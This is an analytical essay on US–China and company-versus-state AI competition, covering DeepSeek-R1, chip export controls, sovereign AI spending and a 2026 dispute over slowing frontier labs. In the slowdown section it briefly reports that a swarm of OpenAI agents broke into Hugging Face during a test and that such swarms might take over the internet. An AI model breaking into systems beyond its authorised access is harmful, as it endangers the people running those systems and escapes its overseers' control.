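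Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power because it had the engineers to use new machinery across many industries. If he is right, diffusion is a sensible strategy in its own right. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, which would give Beijing a reason to set targets for adoption.

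Under this theory, the two states could compete seriously without racing to AGI. Chan holds roughly that position in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, where he calls AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* also argues that the countries have different goals, and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn. But Ding's examples come from technologies that took decades to spread. If AI can automate its own improvement, a leader might get far ahead before diffusion has time to matter.

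### Chinese labs and the Chinese state

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal since 2023, and Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off also known as Z.ai, has the same goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective.

The Chinese government supports the AI industry and tries to keep its experts in the country. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has embodied AI among its main targets, though the government expects local governments and private investors to supply much of the money over about 20 years. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures show that Beijing considers AI strategically important,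 as it does batteries and aircraft.

The Chinese state directs chipmaking more strongly than other parts of the AI industry. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in chips, in which Huawei coordinates chip factories and equipment makers. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026.

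China's chip programme is the best evidence that the Chinese state is racing, and a domestic chip supply could later support an AGI project. But Chan says two rounds of American restrictions greatly accelerated the programme. That fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that American fears of a race could help create one.

Chinese companies compete hard with one another. After DeepSeek released a cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and others cut their prices steeply or gave models away. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi. Within a year of their launch, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. If Beijing were using these companies to race to AGI, it would be funding a lot of duplicated work.

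### How far apart the models are

Recent estimates put Chinese models roughly half a year to a year behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. It combined results from many tests into one index, then measured how long Chinese models took to match each American advance. In May, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported a Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but did not describe the method. Chan estimates the gap at "several months or more", based on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks.

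These figures measure performance on tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests. Distillation also makes the figures harder to interpret, because it helps a lab follow closely behind a leader but is much less useful for overtaking one.

The leading American labs are closer together. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings of the top two models differed by 4.9% in 2023 and 0.7% in early 2025. At 0.7%, voters would prefer the higher-rated model only slightly more than half the time. Votes measure what people like, which is not quite the same as capability, and the figure is now old. But Gul describes the frontier in November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An American lab that paused for three months would probably fall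 behind another American lab well before a Chinese one caught up, which helps explain why releases by American rivals cause the alarm.

### Countries that buy their way in

Other governments are investing in sovereign AI, meaning models or data centres under their own control. The Gulf states have the most money for it. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, with several American partners, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Saudi Arabia set up its own AI company, Humain, the same month. Both countries need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, while Chan describes American data centres with hundreds of thousands.

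The Emirates develop models, including the Falcon series, but they have more influence as an investor and a host for data centres. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and joined its Stargate data-centre project. Some of the capital behind the American companies therefore comes from a foreign state.

France comes closest to having a frontier competitor. The Paris company Mistral trains its own models and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That is less than the four American companies spent on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, but this was mostly private and foreign pledges for data centres, including €30–50 billion from the Emirates.

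India and Britain are spending less. India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. It rents more than 38,000 processors to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices, and supports companies building models for Indian languages. Britain has promised up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. These sums can fund research and specialised models, and make a country somewhat less dependent on foreign suppliers, but they are far too small to compete at the frontier. Governments without a frontier lab still want access to the best American models. Axios reported in May 2026 that Europe was eager to use Anthropic's Mythos, and that the European Parliament had agreed to weaken and delay its AI rules.

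## Three events in which company and national interests diverged

The fourth test applies when companies and their governments want different things. This happened after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, repeatedly over Nvidia's chip sales to China, and in autumn 2026, when the heads of the leading American labs said they wanted to slow down.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and it scored similarly on tests. DeepSeek also made R1 open-weight by publishing its trained parameters, which let anyone download and run it. If the race is among nations, we would expect state funding for such an advance and state control afterward, whereas in a race among companies we would expect DeepSeek to have had private backers and kept making its own decisions.

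DeepSeek's funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded DeepSeek. Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Every company in China has to answer to the government, but that does not mean the government chose to build R1 or paid for it.

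DeepSeek used American chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei discusses reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and could still sell the H20 there when DeepSeek released R1. The H100 had never been legal to export to China, so any that DeepSeek had were probably smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls.

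Headlines put R1's cost at about $6 million, but that figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it built R1, and covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time it had used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.58 million. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it omitted research, experiments and data. Amodei estimated that the 50,000 chips alone had cost around $1 billion, roughly 180 times DeepSeek's figure.

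Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He halved the expected cost again because V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models of a year earlier. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so $6 million was roughly what one would expect.

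Investors reacted first, and on January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company, because shareholders feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. People in Washington saw the same event as a national defeat. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The comparison to Sputnik is poor because the Soviet state built Sputnik, while a hedge fund paid for R1. Sam Altman responded as the head of a rival company might, calling the new competitor invigorating and promising to bring some releases forward.

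Amodei thought R1 strengthened the case for chip controls. He expected AI that surpassed nearly all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but he doubted they could hide purchases worth tens of billions of dollars. He therefore thought well-enforced controls would decide whether China had such AI too. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he still worried about racing, particularly between two evenly matched countries.

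The distinction between thousands and millions of chips is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to test. Supporters can cite a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls work and a strong one as evidence that they need tightening, the loop Liu and Widder describe. Amodei's argument also suited his company, but it is a real argument about national power, and he had called for stricter controls before R1 appeared.

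Beijing embraced DeepSeek once it succeeded. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the day of R1's release, and Xi Jinping included him in a gathering of business leaders in February. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Persistent technical problems forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips for training, though it still tried to use Huawei's to run the model.

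Beijing's and DeepSeek's interests conflicted most clearly over chips, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency and DeepSeek needed chips that worked. Beijing's pressure on the company supports the national view, but the outcome supports the corporate view. The order of events also favours the corporate view, because most of the known state involvement came after the breakthrough.

### Chip sales to China

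A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would presumably block sales of AI chips to its rival, while Nvidia wants to sell as many as it can. The history of chip export controls is therefore evidence of whether national or company interests prevail.

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange to just within the limit and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. In October 2023 the Biden administration removed the data-exchange condition, so the rules covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just within the new limits. It calculates much more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

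The Trump administration changed the export limits several times in 2025. In April it required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments. In July, days after Jensen Huang met Trump, the government said it would allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's computing speed and is well suited to training AI models.

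Chhabra would say that a state bent on winning would not have sold these chips. A few days before the H200 decision, he told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. In the same testimony, he faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly. On the corporate view, the sales happened because a company's lobbying prevailed over the national interest.

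The administration replied that selling the chips served the national interest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who learn Nvidia's software are not improving Huawei's. Lutnick also linked the H20 decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The government may therefore have been trading one national interest for another.

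Beijing's behaviour gives the dependence argument some support. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers initially blocked the H200, although the government later approved some purchases. Beijing apparently considered dependence dangerous enough that it was willing to make its own companies go without good chips. In China, the state's interest largely prevailed over that of the companies. But Beijing's resistance to American chips also limits how much dependence Washington can create by selling them.

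The sales are hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence, because long-term dependence would matter little in such a race. They fit better with a contest over markets and industrial strength, where a government can want both a domestic champion and a foreign customer.

Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. The government tightened the rules again with a measure that took effect on November 19, 2026. Companies need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to rented chips abroad.

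Here the state accepted a cost to chip sellers and data-centre owners. But *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic had been lobbying for tighter controls. The rule is therefore weaker evidence of a state overruling its companies than it first appears, because it gave another group of companies what they had asked for.

### The slowdown dispute

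In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement asking governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and nearly 1,400 people had signed it by mid-September. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, a former employer, was "acting responsibly".

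Four days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test in July. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

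The essay supports both views, because Amodei proposed a truce among companies and continued pressure on China. He blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks worse. But he also wanted any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). To protect that lead, he asked the U.S. government to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

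On the corporate view, competition among the labs should make it hard for them to slow down even when they all want to, whereas on the national view the state should be what keeps them going. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. On September 13 Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called the danger "a hoax" the next day in a phone call with Huang, who was on stage at a conference. House Speaker Mike Johnson also argued that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

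The companies wanted restraint and Trump invoked China in refusing it, whereas in the usual account companies invoke China to avoid regulation. Trump had the power to act. In June, Garekar notes, the White House had used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's adviser, pointed out that no lab needed permission to slow down by itself. The plan's weakness is that a lab that slows alone may lose customers and staff to the others, while an agreement to slow together may be illegal. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public agreement was a conspiracy to give customers a worse product (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI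 and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any one company may slow down for safety, but object to the companies agreeing to do so together.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government at least to "enable" such talks. The companies also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, which the administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some of the industry's critics agreed, including Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a shared limit on the pace of development would protect today's leaders from being overtaken. But a company that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to invite outside evaluators into its training process.

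Competition among companies put pressure on labs to keep going, though no official ordered them to. The government cited rivalry between nations as its reason for not relieving that pressure.

### Beijing's answer and the September summit

The Chinese government objected mainly to the chip controls. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Another state outlet, People's Daily, made a version of the corporate view's argument in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which attributed Amodei's proposals to competition with Chinese firms.

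Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei answers that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. To Beijing, the policy looks like a demand that it accept second place before talks begin. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

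Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the visit as "short on breakthroughs". The channel does not slow anyone's AI development, but it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The agreement shows that Trump was willing to deal with China on AI safety while citing China as a reason not to slow American labs.

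Some safety advocates reject both kinds of racing. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised a congressional commission for recommending an AGI "Manhattan Project" with little evidence that China had one. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that the arms race comparison gets the incentives wrong. She imagined people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Each might sprint for fear that someone else will, although they could all get across by walking carefully.

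Grace's argument applies to both labs and states, and it undermines Amodei's condition that America slow down only as far as its lead allows. If racing endangers whoever does it, being ahead is no protection. Amodei would reply that one side cannot safely slow down unless it can check that the other is slowing down too, and he wants strict verification of any agreement with China. The disagreement is about whether uncontrolled AI or Chinese AI is the greater danger, and how likely each is.

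### What a six-week delay would cost

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, while "holding the line on export controls". The same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate. Anthropic could carry out its own delays alone, but OpenAI's proposal requires an agreement among labs, and that kind of agreement had already led to a lawsuit.

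Anthropic had more reason to fear an American rival than a Chinese one. If the delay postponed its next advance by the full six weeks and everyone else continued at the same speed, any rival less than six weeks behind would pass Anthropic. Epoch AI's estimates put the average gap for Chinese labs at seven months, or about 30 weeks, and the minimum at four months, or about 17 weeks. For an American rival, a gap of three weeks is a plausible assumption, since Anthropic and OpenAI have released competing models within minutes of each other.

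| Rival | Behind Anthropic before the delay | Position after six weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| American lab (assumed gap) | 3 weeks | 3 weeks ahead |
| Chinese lab, smallest gap | 17 weeks | 11 weeks behind |
| Chinese lab, average gap | 30 weeks | 24 weeks behind |

An American lab passes first, by a wide margin. If all the American labs paused together for six weeks, none would gain on the others, and they would lose about a fifth of their average lead over China. They could accept that loss under Amodei's own condition.

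The calculation relies on Epoch's figures from January 2026, which cover public models but not the labs' unreleased ones. If AI is now speeding up research, labs may make more progress in six weeks than they used to, so a repeated or longer pause would be riskier than the table suggests. On the other hand, Chinese labs that learn by copying American models would have less to copy during a pause.

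The first assumption is also too strong, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, the delay gave any rival very little advantage, and the public still does not know whether a lab would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.
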